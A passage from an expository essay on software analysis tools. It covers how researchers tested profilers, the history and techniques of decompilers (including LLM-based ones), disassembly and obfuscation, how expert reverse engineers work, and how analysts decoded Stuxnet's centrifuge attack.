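Mytkowicz and colleagues also built a prototype that sampled at random moments, and it identified methods worth optimising that some of the other profilers had ranked as unimportant. For Pendleton, a programmer who had spent years tuning Java programs, the study explained why changes based on the profiler's output had often made no difference, while others that the output gave no reason to try had helped a great deal.

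Some newer profilers can take samples outside yield points. In *Don't Trust Your Profiler*, Burchell, Larose and colleagues (2023) tested six profilers on 14 small benchmarks, 30 times each. Each profiler usually reported the same method as slowest from run to run, but different profilers reported different methods. A profiler's consistency across runs is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, although three of the newer profilers gave very similar profiles on all but two benchmarks.

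Two years later Burchell and Marr repeated the earlier test with more control. They slowed down short stretches of the finished machine code instead of inserting a calculation into the Java program, which can change how the compiler optimises the code around it. In each of twelve trials they added five seconds to one method. Async-profiler and Java Flight Recorder each detected the change correctly in ten trials, YourKit in nine and JProfiler in two. The conditions were favourable because the added instructions carried full symbol information. When Burchell and Marr turned off a setting that produces more of this information, Java Flight Recorder detected only four of the twelve changes.

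### Causal profiling

A profiler can measure every function's time correctly and still mislead a programmer about where to optimize. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) illustrates this with a program that runs two functions at once on separate threads. Function `a` takes about 6.7 seconds and `b` about 6.4, and the program ends when both have finished. gprof assigns 55 per cent of the time to `a` and 45 per cent to `b`. But deleting `a` would shorten the run by only 4.5 per cent, because the program would still have to wait 6.4 seconds for `b`, and deleting `b` would not shorten it at all.

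gprof's figures are costs, and costs add up to the whole. The effect of a change need not add up with anything. Here deleting `a` saves 0.3 seconds and deleting `b` saves none, but deleting both saves 6.7. A programmer deciding what to work on needs the effect, and in a program with many threads no list of costs supplies it.

Coz, the profiler that Curtsinger and Berger built, estimates the effect of speeding up a line of code by experiment. Because Coz cannot make the line faster, it slows down everything else by pausing all the other threads for a time $d$ whenever the line runs. If the line runs $n$ times, the pauses add $n \cdot d$ to the running time, and Coz subtracts that amount at the end. The result is the time the program would have taken if the line had been faster by $d$ on each run. Curtsinger and Berger call this a virtual speedup.

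In the example above, Coz would imitate deleting `a` by pausing `b` for the whole 6.7 seconds that `a` runs. `b` then needs its own 6.4 seconds, so the program ends after 13.1 seconds. Subtracting the 6.7 seconds of pauses leaves 6.4 seconds, which is how long the program would take without `a`.

Pausing threads every time a line runs would be far too slow. Instead, Coz samples each thread once a millisecond and adds pauses only when a sample falls on the chosen line. A pause of a quarter of a millisecond per sample imitates a 25 per cent speedup of that line. Coz picks lines and speedups at random while the program runs. The user marks a "progress point", such as the end of a database transaction, and Coz measures how much more often the program would reach it.

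Curtsinger and Berger used the results to improve eight programs, including these five:

| Program | Lines of code | Lines removed / added | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite (database) | 92,635 | 7 / 7 | 25.6% |
| Memcached (caching) | 10,475 | 6 / 2 | 9.4% |
| ferret (image search) | 5,937 | 4 / 4 | 21.3% |
| dedup (file compression) | 2,570 | 3 / 3 | 9.0% |
| streamcluster (data clustering) | 1,779 | 1 / 0 | 68.4% |

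The three SQLite functions that Coz picked out took only 0.15 per cent of the running time according to perf, a standard Linux profiler, so nobody reading that profile would have tried to optimize them. However, the test was demanding, with many threads inserting rows as fast as they could, and an ordinary user of SQLite might gain much less. For streamcluster, Coz predicted that speeding up one line would make the whole program slower. The threads were competing for a lock, and faster code would have increased the competition. Curtsinger and Berger replaced the code that made the threads wait for one another with a standard version.

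The researchers could compare Coz's predictions directly with measured results for only two programs. For ferret, Coz predicted a gain of 21.4 per cent and they measured 21.2 per cent. For dedup, it predicted 9 per cent and they measured 8.95 per cent. Coz does not show how to speed up a line of code, or whether it can be sped up, and several other programs would have needed larger changes than the researchers were willing to make.

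Virtual speedups, the fixed stack and the inserted Fibonacci numbers are all interventions, like the ablations that researchers perform on small networks and use to test sparse autoencoders, which find features in language models. People had routinely used profilers for decades before anyone tested them this way, and had mostly assumed that a plausible list of functions was correct.

### The seven questions for profilers

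Profilers mainly lacked ground truth, which debuggers had. No independent record exists of how long each part of a program took, and taking one would change the timing. Burchell and Marr get around this by adding slowdowns to a program, which gives them some ground truth because they know how much time they added and where.

The instruction set defines what `add` does but not how long it takes. The time depends on what is already in the processor's fast memory and which other instructions are in progress. As a result, a deterministic program's timings vary from run to run and with the setup, even though its execution counts stay the same.

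Specifications matter less. "Faster" needs no manual, although Coz's users do have to say what counts as progress.

gprof depended heavily on the way people write programs. Graham and colleagues designed it for "large, structured and hierarchical" programs, in which each function does a recognisable job. It worked poorly on programs whose functions call one another in circles, because it had to lump them together. Merging small functions into larger ones for speed also made its output less informative.

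Compiler writers helped by adding the code that records calls, and profilers such as Coz could use the symbol information that already existed for debuggers. Processor makers shared less information. Mytkowicz and colleagues suspected that one cause of the link-order effect was a part of Intel's Core 2 chip that speeds up short loops, but Intel had not published a full description of it, and the researchers could neither measure it nor switch it off.

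Profilers were always in demand, since slow programs cost money and annoy their users. The US National Science Foundation funded Graham and colleagues, and companies now sell profilers such as JProfiler and YourKit. But customers paid for a list of functions to work on, and they could not easily tell whether it was accurate.

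## Decompilers

A decompiler turns a binary back into something like source code for people who don't have the original, whereas debuggers and profilers mostly serve people who do. The first decompiler grew out of a bet at the US Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego. Caudle (1980), in *On Inverse Of Compiling*, recalls that most people treated the idea as a joke, because nobody could tell from machine code what its programmer had in mind. Caudle considers that irrelevant, since a program has to be unambiguous to run. Both views have merit, because machine code determines what a program does but often doesn't show its purpose.

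### Moving programs to new computers

Joel Donnelly and Herman Englander wrote that first decompiler, D-Neliac, in 1960. It translated machine code into Neliac, a high-level language developed at the laboratory. Whenever the laboratory replaced a computer, it lost its investment in programs written for the old one. A program translated into Neliac could be compiled for any machine with a Neliac compiler. Maurice Halstead, who supervised the project, described a second use in a 1962 book excerpted in *Neliac Decompiler*. A statistics program sometimes failed, and a long search had not found the fault. The mathematician who wrote the program had left. When the program was decompiled, the fault was immediately obvious: it misused an index.

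For the next two decades, companies built decompilers mainly to move programs between machines. *History of Decompilation (1960-1979)* and Caudle describe these projects, among others:

| Company | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, 1963–67 | Move scientific programs from an IBM machine to a Univac | Up to 250 lines a day on one program of 24,000 lines |
| TRW, 1966 | Turn assembly programs into Fortran | 90 per cent accurate |
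| IBM, 1967 | Turn business programs into Cobol | New programs needed 2.1 times the memory |
| Univac, 1972–76 | Move programs to Univac's newer machines | 150 to 320 lines a day |
| Ultrasystems, 1974 | Document the fire control software of Trident submarines | Output hard to read |

Programmers converting assembly code by hand managed 20 to 100 lines a day, so decompilers could be worth using. But most decompilers needed help with the difficult parts, and Halstead estimated that getting halfway from the current accuracy to 100 per cent took as much work as everything before it, so going from 90 to 95 per cent would take as much work as reaching 90. Caudle estimated that a good decompiler would cost about as much as a modern compiler, and expected only computer manufacturers to pay for one, and only if their customers had no other way to move.

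### One function, from bytes to C

Cristina Cifuentes wrote dcc, a decompiler for PC programs, in the early 1990s at the Queensland University of Technology. Cifuentes's supervisors, John Gough and Bill Caelli, had suggested using decompilation for security analysis, according to Van Emmerik, who wrote some of dcc's code. For example, an analyst could look for a virus in a program before running it. The Australian Research Council paid for part of the work.

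*Decompilation of Binary Programs* (Cifuentes and Gough, 1995) follows a small program through every stage of decompilation. Its main function, `fib`, computes Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The source declares the argument as `int x`, which can be negative, and the result as `unsigned`, which cannot. If `x` is greater than 2, the function calls itself for `x - 1` and `x - 2` and returns the sum. Otherwise it returns 1. The source also includes a comment describing what the function computes.

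The compiler turned this into 50 bytes. dcc begins by decoding them into instructions, starting where the program starts and following every path. This is part of the result, with notes added:

```
     8B 76 06   mov si,[bp+6]   ; fetch the argument
     83 FE 02   cmp si,2        ; compare it with 2
     7E 1E      jle L1          ; if it is 2 or less, go to L1
     8B C6      mov ax,si       ; copy the argument
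     48         dec ax          ; subtract 1
     50         push ax         ; hand it to the next call
     ...
L1:  B8 01 00   mov ax,1        ; the result is 1
```

A compiled binary doesn't mark which code the programmer wrote. One C program that only prints "hello world" contained 23 procedures, 22 of which came from the compiler and its libraries. The decompiler dcc recognises many of these added procedures by comparing their first bytes with stored signatures. It also has to guess which bytes are code and which are data, and this is harder when somebody has tried to hide the code.

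The next stage, data flow analysis, traces where each value comes from and where it goes. `cmp` leaves its result in a few bits called flags, and `jle` reads them. C has no flags, so dcc merges the two instructions into one condition. When the program uses a register's value only once, dcc also replaces the register with the expression that produced the value. For example, instructions that copy `si` to `ax`, subtract 1 and pass `ax` to a function become a call with the argument `si - 1`. The compiler split such expressions into separate instructions, but dcc can rebuild them by rule, with little guessing.

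A decompiler has to start guessing when one function calls another, because it needs to know which registers keep their values across the call. Hex-Rays, a later decompiler, relies on the usual calling conventions. Hex-Rays' *Some functions are neater than the decompiler thinks* shows that when a function preserves a register it was free to overwrite, and its caller relies on that, the output contains a variable that apparently never receives a value.

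To recover variables and types, dcc examines how the code uses each storage location. It identifies `[bp+6]` as the argument from its position in memory, and turns the registers `si` and `ax` into two local variables. The instruction `jle` is used for signed comparisons, which matches `int x` in the source. But nothing in the function shows whether the result can be negative, so dcc writes `int` where the source had `unsigned`. Elsewhere, the program prints the result with `%u`, the format code for unsigned numbers, which was a clue to the correct type.

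The compiler also replaced conditions and loops with jumps. dcc represents the function as a graph and looks for familiar shapes. Here two paths separate at the comparison and meet again at the end, which makes an `if` with an `else`. The programmer had written a `for` loop in the part of the program that calls `fib`, but dcc produces a `while` loop. Both can compile to the same jumps, so the choice is a matter of convention. When no shape fits, dcc uses `goto`, a statement that jumps to another line.

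The last stage prints the C code. With a few brackets removed, dcc's version of `fib` compares with the source as follows:

| | Source | dcc's version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the function | `fib` | `proc_1` |
| Type of the result | `unsigned` | `int` |
| Argument | `x` | `arg0`, copied to `loc1` |
| Condition | `x > 2` | `loc1 > 2` |
| Result if the condition holds | `fib(x - 1) + fib(x - 2)` | `proc_1(loc1 - 1) + proc_1(loc1 + -2)` |
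| Result otherwise | `1` | `1` |

dcc's version also stores the result in a second variable, `loc2`, before returning it, but it does the same as the original. The names and the comment are gone, and dcc numbers its variables because it has nothing better to call them. A reader can still find out what `proc_1` computes, because the program prints the word "fibonacci" beside the result and so has to carry that text with it.

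### From recovering source to reading it

Nine years after that paper, native decompilers (those for machine code) still had hardly any commercial users. *Using a Decompiler for Real-World Source Recovery* (Van Emmerik and Waddington, 2004) reports that researchers regularly had to tell people who had lost their source code that the technology was not mature. Many people had this problem, since by one estimate up to 5 per cent of all source code was missing.

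Van Emmerik and Waddington then took on a real case. A group of investors had bought the rights to a speech analysis program. They had the source code of an unreliable prototype and the binary of a better version, whose developers were no longer available. Van Emmerik and Waddington used a commercial disassembler, IDA Pro, along with their own decompiler, Boomerang, and a lot of hand editing. Boomerang had previously handled test files of less than 20 kilobytes, and this program's main file was 670 kilobytes. They recovered about 1,500 lines in 415 hours, including the time they spent improving Boomerang. The investors got the algorithm they wanted and learned that it differed from the prototype mainly in a routine they had not suspected.

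Three years later, Ilfak Guilfanov, who wrote IDA Pro, began selling a decompiler that worked inside it. Hex-Rays' *Decompiler for binary software analysis* (2007) offered it to analysts and programmers in security and compliance. By then many viruses were written in high-level languages, but the people who analysed them still had to read assembly. In Hex-Rays' *Decompilation gets real*, Guilfanov says that "recompilation is not the goal", warns that the output cannot be completely reliable, and advises anyone who wants to recover lost source code to try something else.

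The more modest aim made the tool useful long before it was complete. The version Guilfanov announced could not handle floating-point numbers, but it showed one function at a time, usually within a fraction of a second according to *History of Decompilation (2000-present)*. An analyst who doubted a line could check the assembly in the same program, so an occasional error mattered less than it would to somebody who wanted to compile and sell the result. Analysts' employers paid for Hex-Rays, but the US National Security Agency released Ghidra for free in 2019, so anyone could then use a decompiler.

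### Why Java was easier

Java had good decompilers much earlier. A Java compiler translates source code into bytecode, the instructions for a virtual machine, and keeps the names of classes, functions and fields, along with their types. The virtual machine needs these to connect the parts of a program and check them before running it. Java compilers also leave most optimisation to the virtual machine, so the bytecode stays close to the source. Van Emmerik and Waddington report that decompilers for Java and for Microsoft's similar .NET format usually produced source "startlingly similar" to the original.

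They suspect that, in general, the more information about itself a program needs while running, the more people can learn from its file. In their own project, which was partly in C++, they benefited from information that was in the binary for the program's use, not to help people read it. The program created some of its objects by name, so the binary contained the original names of many classes, and tables for passing messages between windows showed how nearly all the classes were related.

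### Checking against known source

Anyone with a program's source code can test a decompiler by compiling the program, removing the symbol information, decompiling the result and comparing it with the original. They can repeat this with thousands of programs and every compiler setting. Few fields can get ground truth so easily, yet researchers were slow to use it to check correctness. In 2013 Schwartz, Lee and colleagues, in *Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring*, complained that earlier studies had almost never done so. Many had measured how much shorter the output was than the assembly. Cifuentes and Gough, for example, reported that 85 instructions had become 16 for the Fibonacci program, about 81 per cent fewer.

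A decompiler's output can sometimes be checked without the original source. In a recompilation test, people compile the output and compare the new binary with the old one, either byte by byte or by running both. Van Emmerik and Waddington ran both versions of the speech program. At one point, 19 of 20 results were close, but the last was very different because the new compiler rounded an intermediate value differently. The original program held that value in 80 bits for one step and rounded it to 32 bits for another. The twentieth result was already that sensitive to rounding in the original program, so a faithful copy had to be as well. The difference had looked like a decompilation error, but once they forced the same rounding, the outputs agreed to the last decimal place on several input files.

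Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, used known source to find out why decompilers produce so many `goto` statements. Earlier researchers had treated every `goto` as a flaw and tried to eliminate them all, although programmers do write some: the Linux kernel has 3,754. Basque and colleagues traced the superfluous ones to particular compiler optimisations. One of these, jump threading, affects code like this:

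```c
if (a && b)
    puts("first");
puts("second");
if (b)
    puts("third");
```

If `a` and `b` are both true, the second test of `b` is unnecessary. The compiler therefore copies the line that prints "second" into the first branch and adds a jump from there to the line that prints "third". An ordinary decompiler shows the duplicate line and a `goto`. SAILR, the researchers' method, searches for duplicates near a `goto`, merges them and restores the condition.

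They could identify the causes because the compiler GCC can save its version of a program after each optimisation step. They explained all 3,002 `goto` statements in Hex-Rays' output for 1,150 functions. They then tested SAILR on 7,355 functions from 26 packages of the Linux distribution Debian. The last column gives the estimated number of changes needed to turn the output's structure into the source's.

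| | `goto` statements | Average distance from source |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 1,367 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.50 |
| DREAM | 0 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.29 |

DREAM and rev.ng, which Basque and colleagues had to reimplement, remove every `goto`, but their output is furthest from the source because they duplicate conditions or code. SAILR also copies code when it reverses an optimisation that merged duplicates, but it removes most of the unnecessary `goto` statements and stays about as close to the source as Hex-Rays. The tiny difference in distance between SAILR and Hex-Rays means little, because the distance is a crude estimate for large functions. In one case the estimate was 306 and the exact figure was 4. Knowledge of how one compiler works transfers only partly to others, since SAILR also helped with Clang but hardly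 at all with Microsoft's compiler, where it left 12 `goto` statements and Hex-Rays left 14.

### Matching decompilation

Enthusiasts who decompile old video games often apply the strictest recompilation test, which requires their source code to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original game. wal.sh's *Code Decomposition and Reverse Engineering* lists finished projects of this kind for the first three Commander Keen games and the Nintendo 64 game *Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. The enthusiasts typically find the compiler that the game's developers used, write a function in C, compile it and compare the result with the original. Then they adjust the source, perhaps by changing the order of two lines, and try again.

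If decompiled source compiles to a byte-identical binary, it behaves exactly as the original does, even in cases no test would have covered. But the match does not show that the developers wrote the same source. In `sumstore`, the programmer could have left out the variable `t` and written `*dest = x + y;`, and an optimising compiler would normally produce the same seven bytes. Names and comments can also differ without changing the binary.

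Working towards a match seems to bring people closer to the original structure. Basque and colleagues analysed data from Decomperson, an earlier study in which people reconstructed source code by hand from assembly. They looked at 30 participants working on one small problem, all of whom eventually matched at least half the bytes. On average, the structure of the participants' code moved closer to the source as they submitted new attempts.

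### Language models as decompilers

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write the C code. Some models work directly from assembly, while others rewrite the output of Ghidra or Hex-Rays. The result usually looks much more like a programmer's code. Researchers mostly score it by how often it compiles and how often it passes tests. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), for example, reports a recompilation rate and a re-executability rate.

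Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, show that decompiled code can recompile and pass its tests without preserving the program's behaviour. They ran each original function and its decompiled version on many more generated inputs. One test function, `decode6`, divides an image into bands six columns wide, with a narrower one at the end. It came with ten test cases, none of which reached the last band. The version produced by a model called SK2Decompile used one variable for both the normal width and the width of the last band, and passed all ten tests. For the input (100, 16, 8) it returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6), and it was right on only 70 of 100 generated inputs.

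Such errors are not rare. Across three standard test collections, 4.9 per cent of the decompiled functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently on some generated input. Liu and colleagues also tried 291 functions from software libraries on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. "Same behaviour" here means the same on every generated input:

| System | Compiles | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
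|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 13% |

LLM4Decompile's output compiles more often than that of the other systems, but it preserves the behaviour of fewer functions than the Ghidra output it started from. On 287 functions with known security flaws, it raised the share that compiled from 30 to 64 per cent, or 183 functions. In 25 of those 183, however, the crash that reveals the flaw had disappeared. An analyst looking for the flaw in the decompiled code could easily conclude that the program was safe.

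The researchers attribute much of this to models inventing details. When Ghidra cannot determine a type, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4`, which often prevents the code from compiling but shows the reader that something is missing. A model replaces the placeholder with a plausible type or field name that the binary does not contain. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53 per cent of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Models may both invent more and make more mistakes on harder functions, so the inventions may not cause every failure. But a Qwen model that made only small edits to Ghidra's output invented very little, and 5 per cent of its functions behaved differently from the original.

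GLM-5.2 and the Qwen model were not among the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model that compiled its output, ran it on new inputs and corrected the errors might do much better than the models tested here. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) identifies another weakness in current systems, which is how they choose among the several candidate versions that a model produces. A better way of choosing could improve results without any change to the model.

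*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) measures readability separately from recompilability and function, on 640 binaries and five decompilers. People can also make code more readable but less correct without a language model. Van Emmerik and Waddington had warned that decompiling by hand introduces many small errors, and their work on the speech program contains an example. One line of the program divided a width by 30 to set the length of the marks on a graph. Compilers often replace a division with a faster multiplication, and Boomerang reproduced the compiler's version, which multiplied the width by −2,004,318,071, dropped the lower 32 bits, added the width and divided by 16. For a width of 480, this correctly gives 16. Van Emmerik and Waddington tidied the line into the equivalent of `width / 30 + width / 16`, which gives 46.

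### The conditions behind decompilers

Decompilers depend on designed semantics even more than debuggers do, because they must model every instruction instead of letting the processor run it. Early Intel manuals described some floating-point subtractions incorrectly. In the worst cases, Van Emmerik and Waddington wrote a test program and stepped through it in a debugger to see what the processor really did.

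A decompiler needs no specification of the program, since a correct result has to reproduce even the bugs. It usually doesn't need to run the program either, so determinism matters mainly for testing. Liu and colleagues counted a difference on the GitHub functions only if it reappeared in four more runs. Matching decompilation also needs a deterministic compiler, which always turns the same source into the same bytes.

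Researchers had plenty of ground truth, but it came from programs they could compile themselves, which may not resemble the ones analysts most want to read. Nova, a model that works from assembly, produced code that compiled for 58 to 86 per cent of the functions in standard collections but only 11 per cent of those from GitHub. Conventional decompilers have a similar problem. According to *Oxidizer*, most were designed for C and C++ and work poorly on malware written in Rust, a newer language.

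Decompilers also had a readable original to recover. Programmers had written conditions, loops and expressions, and compilers had translated them into machine code in a limited number of ways. When dcc found instructions that only people writing assembly by hand would use, it output that routine as assembly instead of C.

Compiler makers helped decompiler writers, but the companies that shipped binaries seldom did. Borland and Microsoft supplied the source of the start-up code that their compilers add to every program, so dcc could skip it and find where the programmer's code began. SAILR depended on GCC being open source. In 1973, a decompiler written at Stanford worked on all ten of its test programs, probably because the compiler also came from Stanford and the decompiler's author knew which instructions to expect.

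The early decompilers came mostly from organisations that had to move old programs to new computers. The Navy's laboratory and Lockheed had their own programs to move, and Univac had customers who were switching to its newer machines. These users needed decompilers only when they changed computers, but security analysts have a steadier need because new malware keeps arriving without its source code.

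## Reverse engineering without the maker's help

Malware analysts have no source code, no symbol information and nobody to ask, and the people who wrote the program may have worked hard to make it unreadable. Even translating the bytes into instructions, which was trivial for `sumstore`, can go wrong.

### Finding the instructions

Most computers keep code and data in the same memory, and nothing marks a byte as one or the other. The byte `48` starts two of the three instructions in `sumstore`, but it can also represent the number 72 or the letter H.

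A byte is code if some run of the program executes it, and no method can decide this for every program. Suppose a program runs another program P and then, if P ever finishes, jumps to address X. The bytes at X are code only if P finishes. A disassembler that was always right about X could be used to determine whether any given P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. In practice, the difficulty in identifying code comes from jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) adds that instructions on Intel and AMD processors can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so a disassembler that starts at the wrong byte may produce valid instructions that the program never executes.

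Linear disassembly begins at the first byte and decodes one instruction after another. Here is what happens if somebody puts a single byte of data, `b8`, in front of `sumstore`, along with a jump that skips it:

```
What the processor runs:
  eb 01            jmp  (skip one byte)
  b8               data, never executed
  48 01 fe         add  %rdi,%rsi
  48 89 32         mov  %rsi,(%rdx)
  c3               retq

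What linear disassembly shows:
  eb 01            jmp  (skip one byte)
  b8 48 01 fe 48   mov  $0x48fe0148,%eax
  89 32            mov  %esi,(%rdx)
  c3               retq
```

The addition has disappeared, and the function now seems to store half of `y`. The two versions match again by the last byte, so a reader gets little warning.

Recursive disassembly starts where the program starts and follows the jumps, as dcc did. It handles this example correctly, but it can't follow a computed jump. If a program keeps the addresses of its functions in a table and picks one at run time, recursive disassembly may never reach `sumstore` and will leave its seven bytes as unexplained data. Tools fill such gaps by guessing, for instance by searching for bytes that often begin a function. Pang, Yu and colleagues studied nine open-source disassemblers in *SoK* and found that all relied heavily on such rules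 of thumb, which find more code but also make more mistakes.

Disassemblers do much better on ordinary programs than the theory might suggest. Turing's result rules out a disassembler that works on every possible program, but compilers produce only a narrow, fairly regular subset of them. *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries* (Andriesse, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested nine disassemblers on 981 binaries from standard compilers and found that data in the middle of code was much rarer than researchers had assumed. On Linux programs compiled with GCC or Clang, even linear disassembly got every instruction right, because these compilers store data separately. Finding where each function begins and ends was considerably harder. *On the Generation of Disassembly Ground Truth and the Evaluation of Disassemblers* (2020) also describes disassembly as very accurate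 on many real binaries, and traces research on the problem back to at least 1980.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation removes that regularity by rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Malware authors do this to escape detection, and companies do it to protect their products from copying. They may add jumps and useless instructions, or make the program look up system functions at run time so that the names don't appear in its list of imports. Many pack the program, storing it in encrypted or compressed form with a small routine that unpacks it in memory. A disassembler then shows the routine and a large block of unreadable data. Some programs also check whether a debugger is attached and behave differently if one is.

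The processor has to execute even an obfuscated program, so the real instructions must appear in memory at some point. Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering, made this argument in a 2022 conversation with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who wrote it up in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona assumes that there is always a shortcut and looks for it. An analyst can let the program unpack itself and then read the result, or change the program's check for a debugger so that it never detects one. Obfuscation mostly slows the analyst down, although enough of it can make a job not worth doing.

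### How experts read a binary

Reverse engineers can rarely read a whole program. In an earlier experiment, people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about decompiled snippets of less than 150 lines, and real programs can be thousands of times longer. To find out what experts do instead, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 of them to share their screens and repeat a recent job that had originally taken several hours to weeks (*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, 2020).

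The experts began with an overview, then skimmed the parts that looked promising, and finally ran small experiments to test specific ideas. The results usually sent them back to skimming. The table shows how many of the 16 did or mentioned each of the following:

| Activity | Experts |
|---|---|
| Listed the program's text and its calls to system functions | 15 |
| Renamed variables | 14 |
| Ran the program to test an idea | 13 |
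| Used a decompiler | 9 |
| Read some code line by line | 9 |

Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone go line by line through more than 50 lines of code. The experts looked for beacons, the researchers' term for familiar patterns that suggest what a piece of code is for. One expert reading a short function in a card game noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, concluded that this was a deck of cards, and moved on. Another suspected that some malware encrypted its data with Blowfish, a published method. The expert downloaded an open-source version, ran both on a file of zeros and compared the results.

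The experts had already solved these problems when the researchers watched them, so the original work was probably messier, with more wrong guesses. But Yona describes much the same habits, with beginners trying to follow every register while experts make educated guesses and look closely only where a detail matters. Nanda had thought the goal was to turn the whole binary back into source code and was surprised to learn that it rarely is.

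Yona illustrates beacons with a program that opens compressed images. Decompressing an image takes a lot of multiplication with fractional numbers, which is unusual elsewhere in the program. If an analyst finds a large block of these multiplications, and the code that reads image files calls it, the block is very likely the decompressor, though neither clue would be enough by itself.

This works because the analyst knows in advance how programs represent an image, with a height, a width and standard operations on the pixels. Yona calls this a big difference from neural networks, where finding the representations is most of the work. A network that recognises cars also receives ordinary pixels, but no standard describes how its middle layers represent a wheel. Software experts can skip most of a program because they already recognise many of its parts. Nanda suggests building similar knowledge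 for networks by taking small ones apart completely, collecting the patterns that recur and then searching for them in large ones. Nanda thought in 2022 that the field was still mostly at the first of these steps.

### Stuxnet

In June 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware now known as Stuxnet. By August the security company Symantec had worked out that the malware changed the programs on certain Siemens controllers and hid the changes from the operators, but its analysts did not know what kind of machinery the attackers wanted to sabotage. These controllers are small computers that run motors and valves in factories.

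They could nevertheless describe the code in great detail. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the part aimed at a controller called the S7-315 searches its configuration for two values, 7050 and 9500 in hexadecimal, and goes ahead only if it finds at least 33 of them altogether. It then monitors messages from the attached devices for a number that should lie between 807 and 1,210. A counter starts at 1,187,136, rises by up to 60 a minute and has to reach 2,299,104, so the wait is at least

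$$\frac{2{,}299{,}104 - 1{,}187{,}136}{60 \times 1{,}440} \approx 12.9 \text{ days.}$$

After that, the code sets the number to 1,410 for 15 minutes and lets normal operation resume. About 27 days later it sets the number to 2 and then to 1,064, over 50 minutes, and the cycle starts again.

Analysts could get all of this from the binary, but they couldn't tell what the numbers referred to. They asked the public for help, and a Dutch expert on Profibus, a network for industrial equipment, got in touch. Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough*, from November 2010, credits this expert's tips with supplying the critical piece. The organisation behind Profibus gives every type of device an identification number. The number 7050 belongs to a frequency converter made in Tehran, and 9500 to one made in Finland. A frequency converter controls the speed of a motor, so the other numbers were frequencies in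 hertz. Few motors run at frequencies that high, and the United States restricts exports of converters that go above 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium.

The next month, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, linked the frequencies in the code to Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. In 2008 a government official had told their institute, which tracks nuclear programmes, that the IR-1 was designed to run at 1,064 hertz, one of the frequencies in the code. Another, 1,410 hertz, was roughly the speed at which the rotor breaks apart. The wall of a rotor with radius $r$ that spins $f$ times a second moves at $v = 2\pi r f$. The IR-1's radius is about 5 centimetres, so at 1,410 hertz the wall moves at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium rotor can withstand about 440 to 450.

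Stuxnet also contained code for a larger controller, the S7-417. In November 2010 Symantec announced that it understood the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code, but in the dossier of February 2011 it said that the intention of the S7-417 code was unknown. The analysts could see that the code was written for six groups of 164 devices, recorded the incoming signals for 21 seconds and then took control of 110 devices in each group for about seven minutes. Langner (2011), a consultant on industrial control systems, had already reported that the code played the recording back to the controller's own program as fake input, and pointed out that Symantec's update confirmed this. But the commands for the devices were supposed to come from a block of data that this version of Stuxnet failed to create.

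An older version, submitted to a malware scanning service in 2007 but not recognised at the time, contained the missing piece. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that this version built the block by reading the labels that the plant's engineers had given their equipment. The label `PV-A21-8-160`, for example, stood for a valve at centrifuge 160 of cascade 8 (a group of connected centrifuges) in module A21. The module names and the arrangement of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages matched Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where the code closed valves. Like the symbol information that a debugger uses, the labels were names that people had chosen for other people to read, and researchers used them to settle what years of work on the instructions alone had left open.

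Closing valves does damage only in a certain kind of plant. To explain the damage, Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) combined the code with knowledge of enrichment and press photographs of the control room from a presidential visit in 2008. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a system to isolate broken ones and release excess pressure. The attack closed the exits while gas kept flowing in, which raised the pressure and stressed the rotors. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the code kept the release valves shut by giving the pressure sensors a false calibration.

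The two teams still disagree about how the attack on the centrifuges' speed was hidden from operators. Symantec's dossier says the attack played recorded frequencies back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this a common misconception and argues that the screens would have shown normal values anyway, because the code that updates them was suspended. Since both teams have the code, more analysis or a test on a real controller could settle the matter.

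The code cannot show how much damage Stuxnet did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. But they could not confirm that Natanz used either type of converter that Stuxnet targeted, and its centrifuges often broke for other reasons. The number of controllers Stuxnet infected is not publicly known.

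### AI agents

By 2026, AI agents could do much of this work themselves, usually with the same tools that people use. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) finds that most of these agents read decompiled code from Ghidra or IDA Pro.

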